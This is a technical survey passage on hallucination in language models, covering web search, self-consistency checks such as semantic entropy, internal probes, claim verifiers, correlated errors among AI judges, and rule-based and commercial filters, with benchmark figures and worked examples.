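The models' choice of sources probably explains some of the gap between them. Opus cited encyclopedic pages much more often, while GPT-5.2 Thinking more often cited research papers. Encyclopedias state their main points plainly on pages a model can open, so claims based on them are easier to support. They suit someone who wants a reliable overview, but a researcher may need the original paper, and Opus's lower rate doesn't show that it would read that paper more accurately.

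Errors can also carry over between turns. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first replies appeared again later in the conversation. The model receives the whole conversation each time it replies, including its own earlier mistakes. Hallucination rates rose in later turns on the subjects that required citations but tended to fall in programming, apparently because those conversations moved from broad requests to narrow fixes. A user who finds a false citation may therefore do better to start a new conversation.

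### Two cases where search did not help

GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate on law rose slightly with search, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus's rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Neither increase is good evidence that search did harm, and it is safer to conclude only that search brought no measurable benefit in these two cases. Chance could easily produce a two-point difference with about 1,500 claims per condition, or a three-point difference with 600 responses. GPT-5.2's rate on law changed more with the amount of thinking than with search. Without search, it was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

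In law, Opus did improve with search, with the two models at 33.0% and 35.6%. Both had done much better on law than on research or medicine when they answered from memory. Many of the legal questions concern established rules, which the models probably knew already. The remaining errors may come from describing or applying a case incorrectly, which finding the case does not prevent.

In programming, search halved GPT-5.2 Thinking's error rate, so the information it needed was evidently online. Opus may have searched less often, used less suitable pages or written code that relied on functions it never looked up. It isn't possible to tell from the overall rates which of these happened. But search affects models differently, so a deployer should test the combination of model, search tool and subject it plans to use.

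### Why SimpleQA looks nearly solved

On SimpleQA, GPT-5 Thinking with web search answered 95.1% of questions correctly. About 3% of the benchmark's questions or reference answers are thought to be faulty, so there is little room left for improvement. The older GPT-4o Search Preview reached 90%. These scores alone don't show that search has almost eliminated factual errors.

SimpleQA suits search unusually well because each question has one short, undisputed answer, and often a single web page contains it in almost the same words. The model can succeed by finding that page and copying a name or date. A question about the heating value of coke is of this kind. HalluHard questions, by contrast, call for explanations that may draw on several documents, and many of the details appear only in the full text of a specialised paper or guideline.

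SimpleQA and HalluHard also score answers differently. A SimpleQA answer is correct if it matches the reference, whether or not the model found a good source. On HalluHard, the same answer would fail if the cited page did not support it. The longer replies on HalluHard do not by themselves explain the higher hallucination rates, because Fan and colleagues calculate the rate per claim, except on programming tasks. At the same rate, though, a longer answer contains more unsupported claims.

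A high SimpleQA score is therefore good evidence that a product can look up a date or a name, but weak evidence that it can summarise the literature on a drug with accurate citations.

### A test of legal research products

Lawyers can buy retrieval systems that search collections of cases and statutes. In 2024, researchers led from Stanford University put more than 200 questions to three of them, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Their study, *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), counted a response as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support what it said. The study is also the source of 200 of HalluHard's 250 legal questions.

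Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and the Westlaw product on about 33%. GPT-4, answering without documents, hallucinated on 43%. Retrieval from a professional collection reduced errors but left far too many for a lawyer to rely on the answers without checking them.

LexisNexis had advertised linked legal citations free of hallucinations. A link to a real case shows only that the case exists, so the answer can still be wrong even if that claim is true. The Stanford study also counted citations of real cases that did not support the answer, an error that remained common in HalluHard.

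Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study, which tested Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw product designed for questions about case law. The researchers then got access to the Westlaw product and found that it hallucinated more often than Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters replied that its own testing had found the Westlaw product to be about 90% accurate. That figure is not directly comparable with the study's, because the researchers deliberately included difficult questions and some with false premises. A firm choosing a product would learn more by testing it on questions the firm has handled before, with a few false premises added.

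These results are for products from 2024 and are now out of date. They are also percentages of whole responses, while HalluHard's are percentages of individual legal claims, so the 33% for the Westlaw product and the 33.0% for Opus with search measure different things.

### Recent, private and rare facts

Retrieval helps most with facts that pretraining covers poorly, such as recent ones. A model can't learn about a court ruling issued after its training, but a search can find the ruling the day it comes out. If the source changes, the model's next answer can reflect the change without retraining.

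Retrieval also suits private information. A hospital that keeps its records in a searchable collection can control who sees each one, correct mistakes and delete files. It loses much of that control if it trains a model on the records. Training with differential privacy can protect them, but the earlier results show how much the model may then fail to learn. A retrieval system that ignores access permissions could still show one patient's file to another patient.

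The evidence that retrieval helps is stronger for rare public facts. Haque's system had its clearest advantage on obscure dates and precise statistics, and search reduced Opus's hallucination rate by more than 50 percentage points on both research papers and medical guidelines. A search engine can find a fact that appears on only one page, while a model may not memorise something that rare.

Retrieval also gives the reader a source to open, but how useful that source is depends on how long it takes to check. Comparing 24.8 with one row of a table takes a few seconds. The two postgraduate students who annotated answers for HalluHard needed about ten hours to check some 120 claims about research papers, roughly five minutes per claim. Few readers will spend that long on every sentence. Answers are much easier to check when the product links to the exact passage instead of to a forty-page paper.

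## Checking a model against itself

Opening sources takes time, and some questions have no convenient source. Self-checking needs only the model. The simplest version is repeated sampling, in which the system asks the model the same question several times and shows the figure for coke if the answers agree. If they don't, the system can warn the user, abstain or start a search.

### Why guesses vary

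A model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely words, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to show how much the draws can vary. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model puts most of the probability on "footballer", so repeated draws agree. After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many professions, so each draw may produce a different one.

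Their method checks a long text against other versions written by the same model. The model writes a passage at temperature zero and then 20 more versions at a higher temperature. For each sentence in the first passage, a prompt asks whether each of the other versions supports it. The sentence's hallucination score is the average of the 20 answers, with yes counted as 0 and no as 1.

Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style articles by GPT-3, then a leading model. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, so random flagging would be right 73% of the time. SelfCheckGPT was right 93% of the time, averaged over all possible cutoffs, while GPT-3's own word probabilities reached 83–88%. It was harder to find the completely invented sentences in articles that were not invented throughout. SelfCheckGPT, using 20 of the model's own attempts at each article, was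 right 53% of the time on this task, against 30% for random flagging. Comparing each sentence with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead raised that to 65%.

### Counting meanings instead of words

Short answers need a different treatment, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ in wording but not in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a language model judges. With *p* as each group's share of the samples, the semantic entropy is:

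- *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Suppose a model answers the coke question ten times, giving 24.8 seven times, 28.0 twice and 31.5 once. Then:

- *H* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

With ten samples, *H* ranges from 0, when all the answers agree, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when they all differ. A system with a cutoff of 0.5 would withhold this answer, even though the most common figure is correct.

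Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer, 28.0, all ten times. There is only one group, so *p* is 1 and *H* is 0. This is the best possible score, so the error reaches the reader.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of question sets and models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79. Three other methods scored between 0.69 and 0.70: entropy over the exact wording, a classifier applied to the model's internal state, and asking the model whether its answer was true.

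Grouping introduces some errors. When a model dated a television service's launch to "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted two meanings and raised a false alarm. Two versions of a biography may cover different parts of a life, so Farquhar and colleagues split the text into atomic claims and question the model about each one, much as Recall Rewrite does. They then measure entropy over the answers.

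They also say that the method leaves out errors a model has learned from its training data, including common misconceptions. They use the word confabulation only for wrong answers that change with the random seed. For example, a model might name the right target of a cancer drug in one sample and a similar but wrong one in the next.

### The same wrong answer every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on the errors that Farquhar's definition excludes in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. For four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones.

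A score below 0.5 means that the detector often ranked wrong answers as safer than right ones. This happens because a self-consistent error has an entropy at or near zero, while a right answer can have a higher entropy if the model sometimes gives a different answer instead.

This failure is partly a matter of definition, since a test for disagreement can't find errors selected for agreement. But how common such errors are has to be measured. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) took three samples per question from four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and counted an error as repeated if at least two of the three wrong answers matched. For example, all three of one model's answers described the footballer Masahito Noto as a baseball player.

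| Model | Share of errors that repeat, over three question sets |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–67% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59–77% |
| LLaDA 8B | 65–77% |
| Dream 7B | 16–30% |

Llama and Qwen write one word after another, as most chatbots do. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which fill in a whole masked answer over many steps. Llama repeated an error on 19% of all questions in the easiest set and 44% in the hardest.

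Two matches out of three is a loose standard, and some of these errors would vary over ten samples. The grading also relied on matching text, so it may have marked some correct answers as wrong. The percentages could be quite different for leading models, which have learned far more facts. But for ordinary small models, repeated errors seem to be a large part of the problem.

Making models bigger may not reduce self-consistent errors, which a model repeats when asked the same question again. Tan, Sun and colleagues counted these errors, and those that vary between answers, in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, the varying errors fell sharply as the models grew, while the self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If the trend continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

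Checking a model against itself works especially badly for popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA and found that incorrect answers varied slightly more than correct ones, with average entropies of 0.115 and 0.060, but the AUROC was only 0.58. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) looked at four detection techniques, including one based on SelfCheckGPT, and found that their scores tracked whether an answer stayed the same across prompts more closely than whether it was right.

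Changing the prompt between samples, not just the random seed, should reveal some of these errors. In *HACK* (2025), the questions that a model got wrong under any two of seven prompt settings overlapped by only 30–50%. An answer that never changes under one prompt may therefore change under another. But some high-certainty errors recurred across the settings more often than chance would explain, and rewording the prompt is unlikely to expose those.

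### From agreement to a cutoff

A deployer who samples ten answers to a question can treat the share that agree as the model's confidence. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on commercial models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral families, using three difficult question sets. In most combinations of model and question set, agreement was better calibrated than the confidence the model stated in words. This is the best evidence here that the basic idea still works on recent commercial models. The blind spot remains, though, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as Wang and colleagues point out.

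They also identify a bias: using the same samples to pick an answer and to measure its support exaggerates confidence, mostly on hard questions where the top answers are close. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, so the true probability of each is 50%. In ten samples, one of them will usually come up more than five times by luck, and the share of the more common answer averages about 62%. Picking the answer with one batch of samples and measuring how often it appears in another corrects this bias.

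Someone still has to decide how much disagreement is too much. Conformal abstention is a way of choosing the cutoff that comes with a statistical guarantee. It needs no assumptions about how the model works:

1. The deployer collects *n* questions with known answers, of the kind that users will ask.
2. The system answers each one several times and computes its entropy.
3. For each possible cutoff, the deployer counts the wrong answers that would have reached a user.
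4. The deployer picks the most permissive cutoff for which (wrong answers + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) is no more than the chosen limit.

With 999 test questions and a limit of 5%, the cutoff may let through at most 49 wrong answers. The next user's question hasn't been graded, so it is counted as an error too, for a maximum of 50 in 1,000, or 5%. If that question comes from the same source as the test questions, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the user's, and the chance that the user gets a wrong answer is at most 5%.

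The 5% limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only a fifth of them, up to a quarter of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The limit is also an average, so a medical product could meet it overall while doing much worse on rare diseases. The guarantee no longer holds if users start asking about something new.

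Consistent errors cause a different problem by reducing coverage. If the model gives ten identical wrong answers to 8% of the questions, even the strictest cutoff, an entropy of zero, accepts all of those answers. The deployer can then keep errors within 5% only by declining every question, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the product useless. To get the error rate below 8% and still answer some questions, the deployer needs a signal other than disagreement.

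### Asking the model to check its draft

One candidate is to have the model judge its own answer. In the simplest form, a prompt gives the model the question and its proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The probability the model assigns to "true" is the score. On self-consistent errors, Tan, Sun and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.53–0.75 for this method, higher than for semantic entropy in seven of eight comparisons. So models sometimes rate an answer as doubtful even though they give it every time.

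Chain-of-verification is a more elaborate form, in which the model edits its draft instead of scoring it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) includes it among the safeguards that a medical system could combine. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers each question separately, ideally without seeing the draft.
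4. It rewrites the draft to fit those answers.

The third step hides the draft because a model with "28.0" in its context is likely to repeat it. VeriFY, described earlier, trains the model to follow a similar routine.

The questions can bring out a fact that the model has stored but failed to recall in the draft. But if the model has stored only a wrong version of the fact, the check will confirm the error. The rewriting step can also introduce errors, because a model that answers a test question wrongly may then change a correct statement in the draft.

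### Signals from inside the model

Repeated sampling uses only the model's finished text. Someone with access to the model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes while producing that text, which takes much less computing than repeated sampling.

The most accessible of these are the probabilities of the words the model wrote. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that they could catch a consistent error, since a model might repeat an answer and still give its words a low probability. But the signal was weak in tests by Tan, Sun and colleagues, where the average word probability had an AUROC of only 0.46–0.63 on self-consistent errors. Darshan and colleagues found no signal in LLaDA, whose average confidence on trivia questions was 0.951 when it was right and 0.950 when it was wrong.

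A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states to predict whether its answer is right. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that each layer produces for every token as the model processes text. The developer trains the probe on hidden states from answers already marked right or wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues used the hidden state at the last token of the answer, from whichever layer worked best. The table averages their results over four models and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science. A familiar set is the one the probe was trained on, and an unfamiliar set is the other one.

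| Signal | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average word probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, unfamiliar questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, familiar questions | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Probes were the best method on both kinds of error, and on varying errors they matched semantic entropy without any extra samples. Their accuracy fell on consistent errors, and fell further when the questions were unfamiliar. The comparison somewhat favors probes, because the researchers trained separate probes for each kind of error, while a deployed probe would have to handle a mixture.

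*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that fixed readings of a model's internal state fail on these stubborn errors, just as consistency checks do. An AUROC of 0.75 on unfamiliar questions and scores of 0.77–0.92 for the probes in *The Confidence Manifold* on TruthfulQA's misconceptions suggest that this claim is too strong. But at 0.75, the probe still misranks one in four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so it is too unreliable to decide by itself which drug doses a patient sees.

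The Nature paper's results were less favourable to probes. Its internal-state classifier averaged 0.69, well behind semantic entropy, and did worse on question sets unlike its training data. The classifier was simpler, used only the final hidden state and was trained on 400 examples per set, which may explain the difference. Repeated sampling also has an advantage for a deployer moving into a new field because it needs no labelled examples, whereas a probe needs them for each model and preferably for each subject.

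Attention patterns give a further signal when the model answers from documents. As it writes each token, a model's attention heads spread weight over the earlier text, which determines how much each part influences the next word. Lookback Lens, a detector from 2024, calculates a ratio for every head:

- lookback ratio = average weight on the document ÷ (average weight on the document + average weight on the answer so far)

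Lookback Lens compares how much attention a model pays to the source document and to its own draft. For each attention head, it adds the average weight per document token to the average weight per draft token and calculates the document's share of the total. If a head gives each token of an energy table an average weight of 0.002 and each token of the draft 0.006, its ratio is 0.25. A simple classifier takes the ratios from all the heads and learns which patterns accompany unsupported statements, on the theory that a model drawing mainly on its own draft is more likely to be making things up. Because the method measures only whether statements are grounded in the document, it can't show whether they are true, and the ratio means little when there is no document.

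All of these internal methods except word probabilities need access that most deployers lack. A company that buys a model's answers through an online service receives text and sometimes probabilities, but not hidden states or attention weights. It can use a probe only if it runs an open model or if the developer supplies the score. Tan, Sun and colleagues found that applying a probe to a second model as it processes the answer improved detection, but the first model is then no longer checked only against itself.

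### The price of asking again

*Decoding Memories* (2025) identifies the amount of computation required as the main obstacle to self-consistency checks. The articles in the SelfCheckGPT experiment averaged eight sentences, so checking an average article meant generating 20 more and then using 160 prompts to ask whether each of them supported each sentence. Much of this computation was avoidable. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation between the method's scores and human ratings of whole articles fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Replacing the 160 prompts with a small model trained to detect contradictions lowered the score on the main test from 93.4% to 92.5%. Even a method that only checked how seldom a sentence's rarest word appeared in the other samples reached 86%.

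Semantic entropy takes less compute because the answers are short, but grouping them adds work. The method compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions. Ten samples take 18 judgements if all the answers agree and 90 if they all differ.

Repeated sampling is more expensive with models that think before answering, since each extra answer may come with thousands of tokens of thought. A sensible deployer would sample repeatedly only where an error would be serious, or run a less expensive check first and sample only if the result is unclear. Sampling is also a poor use of money if a search would settle the question.

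### Variation in the chatbots people use

Today's leading models still give different answers to the same easy question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. Under the strict rule, a model passes a family only if it answers every variant correctly in all four repeated attempts.

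The top five models got 96–98% of single attempts right and could solve every family within four tries, but under the strict rule they passed only 85.8% of families on average. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the share of families a model could solve within four tries was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than the share it solved every time.

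The top models' errors seem to cluster in certain families, where a model is right on some attempts and wrong on others. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each of the 16 answers in a family right, it would pass about 61% of families, not 86%. Repeated sampling is well suited to catching such errors.

The exam is less informative about factual recall, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. It also overstates how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts.

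Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) covers questions closer to what people ask a chatbot. The British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff then annotated the answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the most sensitive questions. In a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

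SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy don't quite measure how a model's answers change from one day to the next. Answers may change because the developer updated the model overnight or because a search returned different pages. Ten samples taken within a minute would miss both, so a deployer also has to repeat its tests over weeks.

Full Fact's other findings concern errors that a chatbot can easily repeat each time it is asked. Some chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Full Fact is right to score factuality, timeliness and consistency separately for such cases, because a chatbot that quoted last year's benefit rate every day for ten weeks would be perfectly consistent, and asking it again would never reveal the mistake.

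## Checking answers against outside evidence

A verifier that checks answers against the government's current table of benefit rates can catch an outdated rate the first time a chatbot quotes it. Developers also use verifiers' results as rewards in training, and a deployer can use a verifier to check each answer just before it reaches a reader.

### From a draft to a verdict

A verifier for long answers usually splits the draft into atomic claims, finds evidence for each one, and checks whether the evidence supports it. It then blocks, corrects or flags the claims that fail, or sends them to a person.

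Splitting an answer into claims can strip them of context. Suppose an answer says that a 40 mg dose is safe and adds in the next sentence that this applies only to adults. On its own, the first claim is false for children, so it may fail the check even though the answer was right. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) says each claim should make sense by itself, with names in place of pronouns, and be as fine-grained as the verifier expects. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) suggests adding the missing context to see whether the verdict changes. Computer code is especially hard to split. Fan and colleagues found that a web search for a single function could wrongly come back empty because the answer itself had defined that function, so for programming their judge reads the whole response.

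Splitting also determines what gets checked. Treating every sentence as a factual claim unfairly penalises examples and hypotheticals, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out. The extractor that Fan and colleagues built for HalluHard picks out only claims with a citation attached. That suits a benchmark that requires citations, but in a product, a model that cited less would be checked less. The extractor did this narrower task well on ten responses about research, where it found 128 claims, missed none that the human annotators had found, and wrongly included only one. Splitting does not always help, because its effect on accuracy varies with the length of the text and the strength of the verifier (*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, 2025).

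The search for evidence loses more information. For each claim, HalluHard's judge writes a query, gets five results and decides whether to search again, for up to five rounds. In each round it can open about two web pages and one PDF. It then keeps only the passages most similar to the claim, up to roughly 1,500 words, so it may miss a qualification elsewhere in a forty-page paper.

A claim fails if its source supports only part of it. Under the instructions for legal claims, the judge should record no hallucination if a technical problem blocks access to the source. This is reasonable in a benchmark, where a broken link shouldn't count against the model, but a product should mark such a claim as unchecked.

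Every way of handling a claim that fails verification has a drawback. Deleting the claim removes a true statement whenever the verifier is wrong. Rewriting it can introduce a new error, so the correction also needs checking. Adding a warning leaves readers to decide whether to trust the claim, which they may not have time to do. Sending it to a specialist takes time and money.

### Supplied documents and the wider world

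A verifier can compare an answer with the documents that the system gave the model, or with evidence it finds elsewhere. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) covers only the first check, on the grounds that a retrieval system is supposed to answer from its passages. A statement fails this check if it contradicts the passages or adds details they do not contain.

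A sentence can pass a check against the supplied documents and fail a check against the world, or the reverse. If a table misprints a figure, an answer that copies it passes the document check but is false. If the table omits coke and the model correctly supplies 24.8 from memory, the answer is true but fails the document check. For questions about a private contract or a patient's file, the supplied documents are usually the only evidence. For general questions, a check against the world can catch a bad document, but it depends on another search, which can fail in all the same ways as the first.

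### Search snippets and full text

The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which appeared in 2024 with a benchmark called LongFact, checks claims against Google search results. It extracts self-contained claims from a response. For each claim, a model writes a search query and uses the results to write the next one. After five searches, the model labels the claim as supported or not supported by the results.

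SAFE reads only snippets, the few lines a search engine shows under each link. Fan and colleagues say this works for easy facts like those in encyclopedias, but a snippet may not include the table or footnote a technical claim depends on. SAFE may then reject a true claim, or accept a false one because an ambiguous phrase seems to confirm it.

Fan's team compared several automatic judges with two postgraduate annotators on about 120 claims from the ten research responses:

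| Comparison | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on the content |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the annotators' consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's judge with the consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |

The six-point gap between SAFE and HalluHard's judge comes to about seven claims, so its size is uncertain. The reason for the gap is clearer, because in half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about the content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little of the source's text. One such claim was that leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, can contribute to a certain rare decay. The cited review discusses this explicitly, but the snippets showed only that it was a general review.

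Most of the other disagreements were about strictness. HalluHard's judge rejected a physics reference because the article ended on page 645 instead of 644. It also rejected a summary of a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the sample questions for teachers were not in the book, whereas the OpenAI judge accepted them as illustrations. In a trademark case, HalluHard's judge was too lenient and accepted a general rule about puns that the court had not stated. The two annotators also disagreed with each other about strictness, so better search would not remove all of these differences.

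In a separate check of 100 legal claims, an annotator reviewed the machine's verdicts and agreed with 94% of them on references and 86% on content. Seeing the verdicts may have made the annotator more likely to agree.

For ten responses, HalluHard's judge cost about a third as much as the OpenAI judge and took roughly as long. The search calls cost about $0.11, and the rest of the cost was for GPT-5 mini, which did the judging.

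### How much a warning is worth

A verifier can agree with people's judgments most of the time without giving useful warnings. If 5% of claims are false, a verifier that approves everything is right 95% of the time but catches no false claims. How useful a verifier's warnings are depends on what share of false claims it catches, what share of true claims it wrongly flags, and how common false claims are.

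The table shows how a hypothetical verifier would perform on 1,000 claims from a model that gets 5% wrong and 1,000 from a model that gets 1% wrong. The verifier catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones.

| | 5% false | 1% false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 40 of 50 | 8 of 10 |
| True claims flagged | 95 of 950 | 99 of 990 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 30% | 7.5% |
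| Claims passed | 865 | 893 |
| Errors among the claims passed | 10 (1.2%) | 2 (0.2%) |

The verifier is equally good in both columns, yet about one in three of its warnings is right for the first model and about one in thirteen for the second. The second model makes four-fifths fewer errors, but the verifier raises about as many false alarms because nearly all of the first model's claims were already true.

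Deleting every flagged claim is harder to justify when a model makes fewer errors. With the first model, it removes 95 true claims along with 40 false ones, which is worthwhile if a false claim does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a true one does good. With the better model, a false claim has to do more than 12 times as much. Human review also becomes less efficient. At the five minutes per claim that HalluHard's annotators needed, a reviewer finds an error every 17 minutes with the first model and every 67 minutes with the second. When 1% of claims are false, half of the warnings will be right only if the verifier wrongly flags no more than about 0.8% of true claims.

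Searches for invented references run into the same problem. In the computing education literature, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started from 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 (6.5%) as invented. The manual check was deliberately conservative, so a few of the other 434 may be invented too.

A checker's warnings are much more likely to be correct where errors are common. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%), an average of more than four per paper. The checker found only 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted, so it misses a larger share of mistakes than the verifier in the table, but its warnings are far more reliable.

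### Checkers that share the writer's mistakes

A second verifier could catch some of the 10 errors that the first one misses. If it also catches 80% of false claims and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it finds 8 of the 10 but raises about 86 more false alarms. If both verifiers learned the same falsehoods, the second may find none of the errors.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. When one model graded others,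 it overrated those weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much independent evidence a panel of judges provides. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the effective number is:

- *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

The errors of ten judges built on small open models had a correlation of 0.21, making the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. These three models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Adding small models to the three leading ones provided more independent evidence but lowered the accuracy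 of the panel's majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%.

Hossain's judges mostly chose the better of two responses rather than checking facts, and a mistake in the answer key would make accurate models look wrong on the same questions. Both concerns apply less to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), in which Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 open models on problems with definite answers. They measured the gain from a verifier as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all the writer's answers that are right. If the writer gets 60% of questions right and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 points.

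Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from a different model family. The more accurate a model was, the more likely it was to approve a wrong answer that came from itself or a closely related model. Verification helped most in mathematics and logic, where a checker can work through the steps again, which it can't do for a fact such as someone's birthday.

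*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested verifiers on medical questions about images and found that every one was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself. This held even though the study hid which model had written each answer and adjusted for how readily each verifier accepted answers in general. The quality of the model that wrote the answer also matters. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions.

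### A different model, or different evidence

Switching to another model helps only if that model is good enough. In Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But that was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, were no better than Claude's own. Even the best of these pairs missed more than 40% of the errors.

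Even a model built for checking may make the same errors as an ordinary language model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared specialised grading models with ordinary language models and found that the language models also made nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors.

Outside evidence is a more direct way to catch mistakes that models share. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a model can usefully check even its own work because, as the verifier, it can look up a source or redo a calculation, concentrate on a single claim, compare several drafts that disagree, and follow a checklist based on earlier failures. Kim's and Lu's experiments gave the models nothing to look up, so their results are mainly a reason to distrust verifiers that rely on memory. For factual claims, a deployer should probably pay for access to full sources before paying for a second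 model.

### Fixed rules

Fixed rules can check an answer without relying on what a language model has learned, which may be wrong. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper from the company FlowX, describes a check that extracts values from an answer, looks for exact or close matches in the source, and confirms that related figures add up. It combines the results into a score, and the system abstains if the score is too low. Such a check would catch a copied figure with two digits swapped. It could miss a figure copied from the wrong row, because that figure would still match one in the source.

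Rules work best when they limit what the model is able to do. *GROUND* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about a company's data using approved definitions. Its developers tested it with four models on 40 deliberately tricky questions. Without the rules, 41–48% of answers had errors in the filters that select which records to count, and 7.5–13% broke restrictions on who may see those records. With the rules, both rates were zero for every model. The models still used some judgement in choosing what to measure, and the weakest, a version of Llama, invented measures in 4% of cases, down from 70% without the rules.

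The zeros apply only to errors that someone wrote a rule for. Citation checks have the same limit. The automated check in *GhostCite* (2026) compares titles, so it finds references that do not exist but misses wrong details in real ones. It would also pass one invented reference in *Testing Our Foundations*, which had a real title and the correct conference but listed prominent researchers who had not written the paper.

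### Commercial filters

Several companies sell groundedness filters, which score an answer against the documents supplied with it. Deepchecks reports that its filter scored 0.83 on RAGTruth (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025, *ORION Grounded in Context*). RAGTruth is a public collection of model answers in which people marked every passage that the source contradicts or does not support. The filter's model can read only 512 tokens at a time, so it first has to retrieve the right passage from a long document, and it can miss evidence in the same way as SAFE.

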